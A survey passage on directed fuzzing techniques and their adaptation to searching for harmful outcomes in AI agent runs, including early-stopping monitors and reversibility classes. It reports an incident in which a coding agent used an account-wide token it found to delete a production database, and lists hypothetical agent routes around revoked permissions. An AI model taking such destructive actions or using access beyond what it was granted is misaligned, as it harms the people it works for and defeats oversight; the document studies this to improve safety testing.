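Kim and colleagues ran four fuzzers 40 times each on 41 known bugs, for up to 24 hours per run. DAFL was the fastest on 27 bugs and AFL on 6. WindRanger, a directed fuzzer that averages distance only over blocks where a run can turn away from the target, was the fastest on 4, and AFLGo on none. On the 20 bugs that all four usually reproduced, DAFL was 4.99 times as fast as AFLGo but only 1.93 times as fast as undirected AFL. Much of AFLGo's deficit was preparation time. Counting only fuzzing time, DAFL was 2.69 times as fast as AFLGo and 2.80 times as fast as AFL, so AFLGo's distance gave it almost no speed advantage over AFL.

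Following data can also miss relevant code. In one swftophp bug, a dispatching function decides which operations run and in what order, but none of its own data flows to the crash. DAFL left this function out and took 3.6 hours to trigger the crash, compared with 1.4 hours for AFL. With the function added by hand, DAFL took just over an hour.

SelectFuzz keeps the blocks that feed data to the target and the blocks where one branch can reach the target and another cannot. Luo, Meng and Li found in *SELECTFUZZ* that only 12.33% of the blocks with a route to the target were relevant in this sense. Of 18 known bugs, SelectFuzz reproduced 16 and AFLGo reproduced 9, with five runs of up to 120 hours each.

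Luo and colleagues also added each of their two changes to AFLGo separately. Ignoring irrelevant code made AFLGo 6.68 times as fast on average, while their new distance formula improved it by only 39%. Some of the larger gain comes from faster execution, since AFLGo's instrumentation slowed programs by 57% and SelectFuzz's hardly slowed them. Even so, the result fits Wen and colleagues' finding that the formula matters less than one might expect.

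### Short routes that inputs rarely take

The number of steps to a target is also a poor measure of the chance of reaching it, a fault that SelectFuzz addresses with a new distance formula. The formula assigns the target a probability of 1 and every other block the average of its successors' probabilities. A block's distance is 1 divided by its probability, and a seed's distance is the smallest among the blocks it executed.

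In one function, passing the first test leads to a second test, and both branches of the second test lead to the target. The chance of reaching the target from the first test is 1/2, so the distance, which is the inverse of that chance, is 2. In another function, two tests must both succeed, so the chance is 1/4 and the distance is 4. AFLGo counts three steps in the first function and two in the second, so it favours the second, even though it is harder to get through.

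This formula still treats the two sides of every test as equally likely. *AFLGopher* (Bai and Wu, 2025) gives the example of a function that rejects every request unless its token is exactly "admin-token". The target is immediately after that test, but random mutation will almost never pass it. In 96% of the branch statements in its benchmark programs, the two sides were not equally likely.

AFLGopher, their fuzzer, estimates how often inputs take each branch:

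P = (times the branch was taken) / (times the test was reached)

It then gives the branch a length of 1/P, so a branch that inputs take once in a hundred visits has length 100. Adding these lengths suits a greybox fuzzer because the fuzzer can save a seed that passes one branch and mutate it to pass the next. Two such branches in a row have a total length of 200, and the fuzzer needs about 200 tries to pass both, provided that most mutations of the saved seed still pass the first one. A fresh random input would pass both only once in 10,000 tries.

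Many branches have no record because no run has reached them yet. AFLGopher groups branch conditions by meaning, such as all checks for a failed memory allocation, and gives an unvisited branch the average of the visited ones in its group. It revises these estimates as new runs come in. In a sample of 1,000 branches, Bai and Wu found that groups based on meaning closely matched groups based on how often inputs took each branch, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. They report 0.29 for random groups, which should average about zero on this index, so the 0.91 deserves some caution.

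In tests with ten 24-hour runs per target, AFLGopher reached targets 3.76 times as fast as AFLGo and triggered known bugs 5.60 times as fast. Compared with SelectFuzz, it was 2.52 times as fast at reaching targets and 4.52 times as fast at triggering known bugs. No distance can get an input past the token check, but a better one will shift effort to another route if one exists. If the check guards the only route, the fuzzer needs a constraint solver or a seed that already contains the token.

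### Calls missing from the map

A distance also fails when the graph lacks a route to the target, as happens with indirect calls, which AFLGo ignores. If d and e in the first example called T through a pointer, no function except T would have a distance, and AFLGo would have no guidance toward it. Chen and colleagues found that indirect calls made up 44% of all call sites in LibPNG, 41% in the image library libjpeg, and 4% in MJS.

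Hawkeye fills in these calls with pointer analysis, which finds the functions each pointer could refer to. The analysis took five seconds or less for five of the six programs that Chen and colleagues measured, and about 12 minutes for cxxfilt. It errs toward including calls, and the ones that never happen can create false shortcuts. AFLGopher therefore lists every possible call and predicts how likely each one is, using a small neural network trained on the sequences of function calls in earlier runs.

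To see how much the missing calls matter, Bai and Wu built a version of AFLGo that includes them. Against this version, AFLGopher's lead fell from 3.76 to 2.86 for reaching targets, and from 5.60 to 5.07 for triggering bugs. On average, then, the missing calls seem to explain only a small part of AFLGo's weakness. But when a target has no direct route to it, the search has no direction unless those calls are included.

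### Reaching the line without triggering the bug

Reaching the target line may not be enough to cause a crash. In one SelectFuzz test, on the PDF library Poppler, the starting file already executed the target line, but AFLGo ran for 120 hours without causing the crash. SelectFuzz caused it in about five hours. The crash required particular values in memory, and distance to the line does not measure whether the program is getting closer to those values.

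SelectFuzz and DAFL help here because they reward inputs that reach new code affecting the values used at the target. Hawkeye instead changes how it mutates seeds. Before a seed reaches the target function, 90% of its mutations are coarse, such as deleting or replacing whole chunks. Afterwards the share drops to 50%, which makes the fuzzer less likely to destroy the parts of the seed that got it there.

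To test Hawkeye's search separately from its graph analysis, Chen and colleagues combined the analysis with AFLGo's search in a hybrid. Hawkeye and the hybrid were about equally fast on the two target lines that took longest to reach. Hawkeye triggered a crash in Oniguruma, a library for matching text patterns, in 7 of 8 runs, and the hybrid triggered it in 3. The differences on three other Oniguruma bugs were small, so the results are modest evidence that triggering a bug requires different tactics than reaching a line.

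### Estimating how many inputs reach the target

*MC2* (Shah, She and colleagues, 2022) replaces distance with probability, comparing how likely inputs from different parts of the input space are to reach the target. If all N inputs of a fixed length are placed in a row, a procedure compares the two halves and picks the one with more inputs that reach the target. The search splits that half again and continues until it finds such an input. There are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of ten bytes, so 80 perfect comparisons would be enough. Testing inputs one by one, with no information except whether each reached the target, can take a number of tries proportional to N.

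Real comparisons are sometimes wrong. MC2 therefore never discards a half. It gives each region a weight, raises or lowers the weights after every comparison, and makes the next split where it divides the total weight most evenly. If each comparison is wrong with probability p, and p is below 1/2, then the expected number of comparisons needed to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ is on the order of

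(1 − δ) × log N / (1/2 − p)²

Shah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each query returns a fixed amount of information. Because of the denominator, a procedure that is wrong 40% of the time needs about 24 times as many comparisons as one that is wrong 1% of the time.

The result rests on having a procedure that is right more often than not. Exact counting is intractable, so MC2 estimates the counts from five runs per region:

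1. It chooses a route to the target and forces the program along it, so that every test on the route gets evaluated even if the input fails an earlier one.
2. For each test, it records the share of inputs that satisfied it. If none did, it computes an upper bound from how close the compared values came.
3. It takes the lowest share on the route as its estimate of the share that reaches the target.

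These estimates are not guaranteed to identify the correct half more than 50% of the time on an arbitrary program, and MC2 sets p to a fixed 0.01. The theorem therefore applies to an ideal version of the tool, and experiments are needed to show how well the real one works.

On the Magma benchmark of real bugs, with 20 runs of six hours each, MC2 triggered 28 bugs and AFLGo triggered 12. The median speed-up was 38, which is more representative than the mean of 134 because a single bug with a ratio above 1,661 raises the mean.

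One of the 28, a division by zero in LibPNG, shows what the compared values add. Triggering it requires an image width of exactly 1,431,655,765 and three colour channels. MC2 triggered it in 3 minutes and 17 seconds on average, and AFLGo did not trigger it in six hours. Kim and colleagues had left the same bug out of the DAFL benchmark because none of their fuzzers could reproduce it in 24 hours. The test setups differed, but a control-flow graph contains no information about whether one width is closer to the right one than another.

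### Asking a language model for the missing signal

Static analysis can also show a route that the program's own conditions rule out. In cxxfilt, a function crashes when the name it is reading starts with a very large number. The program can call this function from two places; one call passes the name along unchanged, and the other happens only after a check that the next character is not a digit. The graphs contain both calls. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics*, calculate that AFLGo, WindRanger and DAFL would all favour a seed that takes the second call, even though it can never lead to the crash.

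The fuzzer Staczzer first finds the functions that might lead to the target. A language model then reads the code and predicts the call stack at the crash. A seed's score is the number of places in the predicted stack that it executed. In the cxxfilt example, the promising seed scores 2 and the hopeless one scores 1.

The model predicts the call stack much better than it predicts every block on the path. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true items they include, was over 0.70 for call stacks and about 0.20 for full paths. Even the true full path guided the fuzzer little better than the true call stack, because small mutations can cause large, irregular changes in which blocks run.

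On the 41 bugs from the DAFL experiments, Staczzer was 2.13 to 3.14 times as fast as five other fuzzers, including DAFL and AFL. These bugs have been public for years, and bug reports often include a stack trace, so the model may have memorized some of the answers. Memorization cannot explain the ten new vulnerabilities that Staczzer found in current versions of software.

*Locus* (2026) uses a language model to write intermediate predicates, which are conditions that should become true on the way to the target. For the cxxfilt bug, a useful predicate might be "the number read so far is larger than the output buffer". A fuzzer could then detect progress even when an input reaches no new block or call.

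SeedSmith keeps the same distance measure but has a language model write starting inputs that start closer to the target. The Poppler test suggests how much the starting input can matter. AFLGo failed to trigger the crash in 120 hours when it started from the original PDF of about 55 kilobytes. After Luo and colleagues trimmed the file to about 40 kilobytes, keeping the parts relevant to the bug, AFLGo triggered the crash in 71.3 hours.

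### Matching the measure to the failure

Filtering out irrelevant code is the best-supported first change, since Luo and colleagues measured a large effect from it alone. The choice after that depends on where the search is going wrong:

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most new seeds come from features unrelated to the target | Irrelevant coverage | Track only code that feeds data to the target or decides whether a run can reach it |
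| Seeds on a long but workable route get little energy | Averaging | Add credit for functions that lead to the target, or sum over relevant code |
| The search stalls at one test while other routes remain open | A short route that inputs rarely take | Weight each branch by how often inputs take it |
| Code that clearly leads to the target has no distance | Missing indirect calls | Add the possible calls with pointer analysis |
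| Runs execute the target line but nothing crashes | Wrong values at the target | Reward code that changes those values, and mutate more gently |
| A test on the only route needs one exact value | No sense of being close to that value | Measure how near the compared values came, or supply a better starting seed |
| The closest seeds follow a route that the program's conditions rule out | False routes in the graph | Compare runs with a predicted call stack |

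## Stopping runs that cannot reach the target

A better distance measure helps a fuzzer choose which seeds to mutate, but every mutated input still runs to the end, even if it can no longer reach the target after the first few steps. *BEACON* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) found that more than 95% of the inputs AFLGo ran in 24 hours on four known bugs never reached the target location. The Beacon fuzzer stops a run once its analysis shows that the run cannot reach the target.

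If the control-flow graph has no route from a block to the target, Beacon inserts a statement at that block to end the run. Runs are harder to rule out when the graph still has a route but their values will fail a later test.

### Working backwards from the target

Huang and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a short program that sets a variable w near the start. If another variable, x, is below 20, the program later subtracts 15 from w. Otherwise it replaces w with 15 − w. The target comes after a test that w is greater than 10. Beacon starts from that test and works backwards:

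1. Just before the test, w must be above 10.
2. On the branch that subtracts 15, w − 15 must be above 10, so w must start above 25.
3. On the other branch, 15 − w must be above 10, so w must start below 5.
4. Where the program first sets w, its value must therefore be below 5 or above 25.

Beacon inserts a check right after that point, so a run with w = 12 ends there instead of continuing to a test it will fail.

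A condition like the one in step 4 is a precondition, which must hold at an earlier point for the target to be reached. The weakest precondition is the least restrictive condition that guarantees the target is reachable. Finding it relies mainly on two rules. Moving back over a test adds the test's condition, and moving back over an assignment replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it, as in steps 2 and 3.

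No tool can compute the exact weakest precondition for every program, and when a tool can compute it, the result may be a long formula that needs a slow constraint solver. Beacon therefore approximates the precondition with intervals, which are ranges of allowed values for each variable. Intervals are quick to compute, and checking one during a run takes only one or two comparisons with a constant.

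Intervals over-approximate the weakest precondition, so they include every value from which the target is reachable and some from which it isn't. In the example, a run with x = 30 and w = 40 passes the check because 40 is above 25. But x = 30 sends the run down the branch that turns w into −25, so it fails the final test. Beacon misses this because it checks each variable separately.

This kind of error wastes some time but never stops a run that could reach the target. If the allowed values include every value that can lead to the target, a run with any other value cannot get there. An analysis that considered only some of the paths could stop a run that was about to succeed.

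### Keeping the ranges narrow

A check that allows almost everything is safe, but it stops too few runs to be useful. Ordinary interval analysis widens its ranges in two situations, and Beacon has a fix for each.

The first remedy, relationship preservation, records how variables depend on one another. On the way to the target, the example program also requires that v = y − x, v < 60, x < 40 and z < 2y. Ordinary interval analysis finds the limits on v and x but derives nothing from the equation, because it has no limit for y yet. Beacon keeps the equation, so once it has the limits on v and x, it can derive y < 100 and therefore z < 200.

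The other remedy limits the precision lost when branches are merged. The smallest single range that contains both "below 5" and "above 25" is all numbers, so after merging those two branches, the check on w would rule nothing out. Keeping every branch's range separate would avoid this, but 20 if-else statements in a row give more than a million paths. Beacon uses a bounded disjunction, which keeps up to five alternatives and merges those that lose the least precision. Suppose the limit were two and the alternatives were w below 5, w between 25 and 40, and w above 55. Beacon would merge the last two, which wrongly admits the values from 40 to 55, because merging the first two would admit the wider gap from 5 to 25.

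Raising the limit stops few additional runs. On LibPNG, raising it from 5 to 50 increased the share of runs stopped from 92.9% to 93.8%, but lengthened the analysis from 85 seconds to over an hour. On four of the eight projects tested, the analysis ran out of memory at a limit of 50.

### What early stopping gained

Huang and colleagues built Beacon on top of AFLGo and compared the two on 51 known vulnerabilities in 14 programs, with ten repetitions and a limit of 120 hours. Beacon stopped 82.9% of runs early and reproduced all 51 vulnerabilities, while AFLGo missed 34. Beacon was 11.5 times as fast on average, including its analysis time. This average appears to count each of AFLGo's misses as 120 hours, in which case it understates the difference.

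Beacon's analysis took from 16 seconds to more than four and a half hours. For one bug in xmllint, Beacon needed ten minutes of fuzzing, but its hour and a half of analysis offset most of its time advantage over AFLGo.

Shorter runs explain only part of Beacon's speedup. On one swftophp bug, Beacon stopped 85.8% of its runs and succeeded in 1.76 hours, while AFLGo had not succeeded after 120 hours. Even if the stopped runs had taken no time, stopping them would have made the search only about seven times as fast, but Beacon was at least 68 times as fast. The rest of the speedup probably comes from better seeds. A run that ends at a failed check covers no new code beyond it, so the fuzzer keeps fewer seeds that lead away from the target. Beacon's checks also sped up fuzzers that don't use distance to the target. AFL became 6.31 times as fast, and AFL++, a newer fuzzer based on it, became 11.86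 times as fast.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the preconditions contributed by removing them and keeping only the stops based on the control-flow graph. The full version of Beacon stopped 29.1% more paths and was between 1.1 and 18.4 times as fast, depending on the bug. The version without preconditions failed to reproduce at least one bug within 120 hours. Removing either relationship preservation or bounded disjunction made Beacon up to about five times slower.

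The checks slowed programs by 5.7% on average. They save the most time when they come before slow work. In one program where Beacon found a bug, the code reads a few header fields, spends a long time processing the whole input, and only then tests the fields that decide whether it crashes. Beacon's check comes before the processing and ends runs that cannot trigger the crash.

### Loops and hidden calls

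Beacon's analysis has trouble with complicated loops. Kim and colleagues tried it on the swftophp bug with more than 80 record parsers. The ideal precondition is that the record's type is 46, but Beacon inferred none from either of the functions that read and dispatch the records, because of their loops. Beacon took 1,058 seconds to trigger the crash and plain AFL took 283, although AFL's build also included memory-error checks that Beacon doesn't support.

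In a separate comparison on the 41 bugs from the DAFL experiments, Beacon reproduced 18 in more than half of its runs, and DAFL reproduced 23. On the bugs that both usually reproduced, DAFL was about 20 times as fast overall but only 4.3 times as fast in fuzzing time alone, so Beacon's long analysis accounts for much of the gap. A faulty analysis also does less harm to DAFL, because DAFL never stops a run and an input can still reach the target through code wrongly marked as irrelevant.

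*One Fuzz Doesn't Fit All* (Srivastava, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) introduces SieveFuzz, which lists the functions from which the target is still reachable and ends a run that enters any other function. It does not compute preconditions. When a run makes an indirect call that was missing from the call graph, SieveFuzz adds the call and updates the list. If the graph has no route to the target at first, SieveFuzz fuzzes without direction until one appears. The initial analysis took 59 milliseconds on average, and the updates took less than six seconds in a day of fuzzing.

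SieveFuzz removed 29% of functions on average, and its value depends on how much of the program is irrelevant to the target. In the image tool jasper, it could remove only 8% of functions and found the bug in 6 of 10 runs, while Beacon, which uses finer checks, found it in all 10. Across seven bugs, however, SieveFuzz succeeded in an average of 8.7 out of 10 runs, compared with 5.4 for Beacon.

Beacon never found three of those seven bugs because it stopped runs that could have reached them. One was a crash in a language interpreter, in the "else" branch of a statement inside a loop. A run could trigger it only by taking the "if" branch first, but Beacon had marked that branch as a dead end. The other two, in an image converter, depended on a function that the program passes to the C standard library, which then calls it. Beacon's analysis did not detect this call, so it marked the function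 as a dead end too.

Beacon is therefore guaranteed never to stop a run that could reach the target only if its graph is complete and its analysis is correct. SieveFuzz can also stop such runs. Once it has found one route to the target, it stops runs that leave the listed functions, so it may never find a second route through an indirect call in a function it has ruled out. Srivastava and colleagues did not observe this in their tests.

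Including too many paths is safer than including too few, but it wastes time on runs that cannot reach the target. Yu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *RustGo*, applied a general reachability analysis to Rust programs and found that about 28% of the paths it marked as reachable were unrelated to the target. Analysing many targets at once is also less precise, because the analysis has to keep every path that leads to any of them. Their fuzzer, RustGo, therefore analyses each target separately and switches between the resulting sets of stopping points as it runs.

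Another approach is to have a language model propose a stopping rule and then verify it. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a LibPNG bug that requires the image file to contain a colour palette. The model first proposed a palette check near the crash, where the program already had a similar test. It then moved the check to the point where the program starts reading the image data, since the palette has to come before the data. Symbolic execution looks for a path that reaches the target while violating the proposed condition, and Locus accepts the condition only if there is none. The three-line palette check made AFLGo eight times as fast at triggering the bug.

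### Hard rules for stopping an agent

Nobody can work backwards through a language model's choices as Beacon does through a program's branch conditions. But an agent's environment is mostly ordinary code, and it can make an outcome impossible whatever the model does. Suppose the target condition is that the agent deletes a customer database. If, midway through the run, an administrator revokes the only permission to delete it and nothing can restore that permission, no continuation can meet the condition, so the search can safely stop the run.

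Other hard rules work the same way. If a deletion takes three more tool calls and the agent has only two left in its budget, it cannot complete the deletion. If the target is an irreversible deletion and the environment has just stored a backup that the agent cannot touch, deleting the original would no longer be irreversible.

These rules are sound only if the tester has thought of every route to the outcome. An agent without permission to delete a table might still overwrite it, run a script under another account, or persuade the user to restore its access. Missing such a route, like missing the call through the C library, makes the search stop runs that could have succeeded.

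Hard rules of this kind are so far only a reasonable design, and they will often rule out few runs. An agent with access to a database usually keeps that access until the end of the task, so a deletion remains possible even when it is very unlikely. Stopping such a run relies on a prediction that could be wrong.

### Stopping on a prediction

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting task failure. It aims to stop agents that are going to fail while sparing at least a chosen share of those that would succeed. This share is called the recall.

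The method uses probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden state (the internal numbers it computes while producing text). A probe scores the agent after each of the first six rounds of interaction, and the run ends if the score exceeds that round's threshold. Ruan and colleagues call this series of checks a cascade.

A successful run has to survive all six checks, so limiting the losses at each one separately isn't enough. If each check lets 98% of successful runs through, overall recall could still be as low as 88%, which happens if every check stops different runs. It would be 98% if they all stopped the same ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore set the thresholds together:

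1. They train a probe for each round on completed runs, and score each run with probes that were not trained on its task.
2. For each check, they consider six possible recall levels from 85% to 100%. They use one set of tasks to find the threshold that meets each level with 95% confidence.
3. They try all 46,656 combinations of levels on a second set of tasks. Among those whose overall recall is at least two percentage points above the goal, they choose the one that saves the most.
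4. They measure recall and savings on the remaining tasks. If no combination qualified in step 3, the cascade stops nothing.

The tests used three small models in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent makes an item by following recipes, and in WebShop it buys a product that matches a request. The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 ways of splitting the tasks. The last column shows the best result with a single check.

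| Environment and model | Saved at 90% recall | Saved at 95% recall | Single check, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

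Average recall was always within 2.4 points of the goal, but individual splits sometimes fell short. In a separate test with Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, up to 4 of 20 splits missed the goal even with the two-point margin.

A tester who needs a firmer guarantee can freeze the cascade and try it on fresh runs. If its true recall were only ρ, the chance that n successful runs would all survive is ρⁿ. Certifying a recall of ρ with 95% confidence therefore takes enough successes to push ρⁿ down to 0.05:

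n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ

A recall of 90% requires at least 29 successes, 95% requires 59 and 99% requires 299. Losing even one success raises the number needed.

### From failed tasks to other outcomes

Ruan and colleagues did not test the cascade in a search for unwanted outcomes. Such a search would need to keep the runs that will meet the target condition, so the probes would have to be trained to predict which runs will not meet it. The original cascade stops runs that are likely to fail. Reusing it unchanged in a search for abandoned tasks, which are a kind of failure, could discard the runs the search is meant to find.

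Rare outcomes also make calibration expensive. If 5% of runs are hits, collecting the 29 hits needed to certify 90% recall takes about 580 complete runs. At the SWE-bench prices of $0.71 to $3.56 per run, that costs roughly $400 to $2,100. Training the probes and setting the thresholds requires more hits. In ALFWorld, a harder environment of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs. With so few successes for calibration, the cascade saved 4.3% of tokens at a recall goal of 90%.

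Probes also need access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. When Ruan and colleagues replaced the probes with simple measures of the agent's behaviour, the savings at 95% recall for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop fell from 41.6% to 9.9%.

### Hits per unit of compute

Early stopping can be worthwhile even if it loses some hits. Suppose a complete run costs $1 of compute and 5% of runs are hits. A budget of $1,000 pays for 1,000 runs and gives about 50 hits. If early stopping keeps 90% of the hits at 40% of the cost, the same 1,000 runs cost $400 and give 45 hits, so the full $1,000 pays for 2,500 runs and gives about 112 hits. That is 2.25 times (0.9/0.4) as many hits per dollar. Ruan and colleagues' best result has almost exactly these proportions, with successful runs in place of hits.

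This calculation ignores the cost of monitoring. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, include it in a formula for the cost of each retained success, relative to the cost without stopping:

(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Here g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successes lost. Stopping lowers the cost per success only if g is greater than m + r. In one of their tests, the language model Claude Opus 5 read the recent steps of coding agents and judged whether they would fail. Stopping on its judgements avoided 16.0% of running costs, but making those judgements cost 44.9% as much as the original runs. It also lost 4.3% of successes, so each remaining success cost about 35% more.

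Liang and colleagues' own monitor, StopLoss, is a group of small language models trained on completed runs. It uses only the agent's three most recent actions and their results, so it also works with closed models. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it lowered the cost per success by 4.5% for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna while keeping 99% of the successes.

The same monitor shows that a calibrated limit can fail when the benchmark changes. Liang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to lose at most 5% of successes. With the same agent and threshold, the monitor lost 27.8% of successes on SWE-bench Pro, a second benchmark with longer runs. It checks longer runs more times, so it has more chances to stop one that would have succeeded. Cost per success still fell by 24.2%, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

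A directed search is prone to this kind of failure because it keeps changing the faults, so the new runs may differ from those used for calibration. The lost hits may also have something in common. If the monitor tends to stop runs in which the deletion comes late, after many harmless steps, the search may miss late deletions entirely, even if it finds many other hits.

One safeguard is to let a random tenth of the runs marked for stopping continue to the end. Hits among these runs show how many hits the search is losing and of what kind, and can reveal a route to the outcome that a hard rule wrongly excluded. In the earlier example, this would raise the compute used from 40% to 46% of the original and the share of hits kept from 90% to 91%. The search would still find almost twice as many hits per unit of compute as one that never stops a run early.

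## Turning an agent outcome into a condition that can be checked and graded

Early stopping only makes sense once the tester has defined exactly what counts as a hit. This is easy for a line of code, because the instrumentation records whether the line ran. But an irreversible deletion depends on the order of events and the resulting state, and an abandoned task depends on something that did not happen. Some directed fuzzers already handle targets like these in programs.

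### Events in the right order

A use-after-free bug occurs when a program allocates a piece of memory, frees it, and then uses that same memory. The program often doesn't crash, so a fuzzer that only looks for crashes misses the bug. Nguyen, Bardin and colleagues built the fuzzer UAFuzz to find these bugs in *Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities*. The tester gives UAFuzz the places in the code where the allocation, free and use happened in a known case, along with the function calls that led there.

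The UAFuzz paper's toy program has the bug only if its input starts with "AFU", with one letter for each event. AFL quickly finds "AAAA", "FFFF" and "UUUU", which trigger the events one at a time. An input like "AFAA" comes closer to the bug by triggering the first two events, but AFL discards it because it executes no new code. UAFuzz keeps it because it reaches four of the five target locations, more than any earlier input. UAFuzz triggered the bug within 20 minutes, and AFLGo did not trigger it in two hours.

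There are several ways to count such progress. The input "ABUA" allocates the memory and uses it but never frees it, and it scores as follows:

| What UAFuzz counts | In order, up to the first miss | In any order |
|---|---|---|
| All five target locations | 2 | 3 |
| The three memory events | 1 | 2 |

The unordered counts include the use, although a use without a free is harmless. The ordered counts, however, cannot distinguish two inputs that both miss the first event, even if one of them triggers the other two. UAFuzz therefore ranks seeds by the ordered count of all locations, breaks ties with the ordered count of events, and breaks any remaining ties with the unordered count of locations.

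Energy is calculated from the ordered count and two rescaled scores:

p = (1 + t) × ẽ × (1 − d̃)

Here t is the number of target locations reached in order, and d̃ is a distance that favours calls likely to lead from one event to the next. The score ẽ rewards a run for taking branches that keep the next target location reachable. If the two rescaled scores are equal, "AFAA" with t = 4 gets 5/3 times as much energy as "AAAA" with t = 2.

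In ten runs on each of 13 known bugs, UAFuzz succeeded in 34% more runs than a version of AFLGo that Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt to work without source code, and it took half the total time. Adding the new seed selection, distance and schedule one after another improved the results at each step.

Confirming a use-after-free takes a slow memory checker, so UAFuzz sends it only the inputs that triggered all three events in order, which were 9.2% of the total. An agent search can save effort in the same way, for example by not testing whether a deletion can be undone if the run deleted nothing.

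### Following progress with an automaton

Temporal logic adds words like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so it can express a target such as "the warning never came", which a fixed list of events cannot. For example, a rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic* requires that, after every "acquire" event, no kill or crash occurs until the matching "release".

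*Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduces LTL-Fuzzer, which searches for runs that break such a rule. For example, the file server Pure-FTPd should send a "quota exceeded" reply when a user has stored too much. A run breaks this rule if quotas are on, a user exceeds their quota, and the server never sends the reply.

LTL-Fuzzer translates the violation into a Büchi automaton, a small map of states connected by events:

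- **State 0:** quotas are off. Switching them on leads to state 1.
- **State 1:** quotas are on. A user who exceeds the quota moves the run to state 2.
- **State 2:** the user is over the quota and the server has not replied. This is the accepting state, in which the rule is being broken. If the reply comes, the run is back in state 1.

LTL-Fuzzer records the relevant events as the program runs and uses them to track the run's state in the automaton. A run in state 0 is two steps from the accepting state, and a run in state 1 is one step away. The fuzzer saves the part of the input that brought the program to its current state. It prefers saved parts with fewer steps left and mutates the input that follows them.

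Reaching state 2 does not prove a violation, because the server might still reply. LTL-Fuzzer therefore looks for a loop. If the program returns to an earlier state without having sent the reply in between, it could repeat the same steps forever and never reply. Using such rules, taken from network protocol specifications, LTL-Fuzzer found 15 previously unknown bugs.

Agent runs end, which makes absences easier to check. "Never" can simply mean "not before the end of the run".

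### A deletion that was irreversible only for some people

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, on 24 April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. A single API call removed the database and its volume-level backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

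The database was on a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that deleting the volume would help. It found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account, and used it to call Railway's API. The API deleted the volume immediately without offering an undo, whereas Railway's dashboard would have given the customer 48 hours to undo the deletion.

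Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that PocketOS was first told its data could not be recovered, but that Railway then restored it. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had also told another customer that such deletions were permanent. Documentation and support staff are therefore not fully reliable guides to what can be undone. Within a week of the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API, too, could now be undone for 48 hours.

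So the provider could reverse the agent's call, but the customer could not. If the agent had made the same call a week later, the customer could have reversed it too. A log showing that the agent called the delete function is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the target condition has to state who may undo the action, by what means, and by when.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for agents' actions:

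| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changed | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state, before any outsider has seen or acted on the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that leaves a small trace when someone removes it |
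| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access and availability | A deletion that only the provider's staff can reverse |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Sending private text to an outsider |

R1 requires that the earlier state is fully recorded, that the person or organisation the agent acts for can restore it without anyone's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When an action has several effects, the action is classed by its worst effect.

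By these criteria, the PocketOS deletion looked like R4 but was R3, because Railway could restore the data. Under the new rules, the data loss alone could be R1 for 48 hours. The deletion as a whole might still be R3, since the database is unavailable until someone restores it. A tester who targets only R4 would have missed this incident. If "irreversible" means the customer cannot undo the action with the means available, the condition should include the R3 cases that need the provider's help.

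Looking up a tool's class in a table is a poor substitute for checking. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, but when Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's suggestions, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. One label may not be enough for an action such as closing a browser tab. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari.

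The classes also assume that each call works as requested, and a fault search deliberately breaks that assumption. If a backup tool reports success without saving anything, the next deletion may still be labeled "restorable".

A better check is to attempt the recovery, but restoring the original state can destroy data. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Removing the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. A check that only compared the database before and after would have passed this as a clean recovery.

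These findings suggest the following oracle for irreversible actions:

1. Before the run, save the state that matters. List who may restore it, by which routes and within what time.
2. After the run, copy the environment and read its true state directly, because a fault may have falsified the tool results in the trajectory.
3. If the agent changed or deleted something that matters, try each listed route on the copy, with only the permissions of the person or organisation concerned.
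4. Compare the result with the saved state, and check that legitimate later changes have survived.
5. Check separately whether anything left the environment, such as an email or a payment, since restoring a database cannot recall it.

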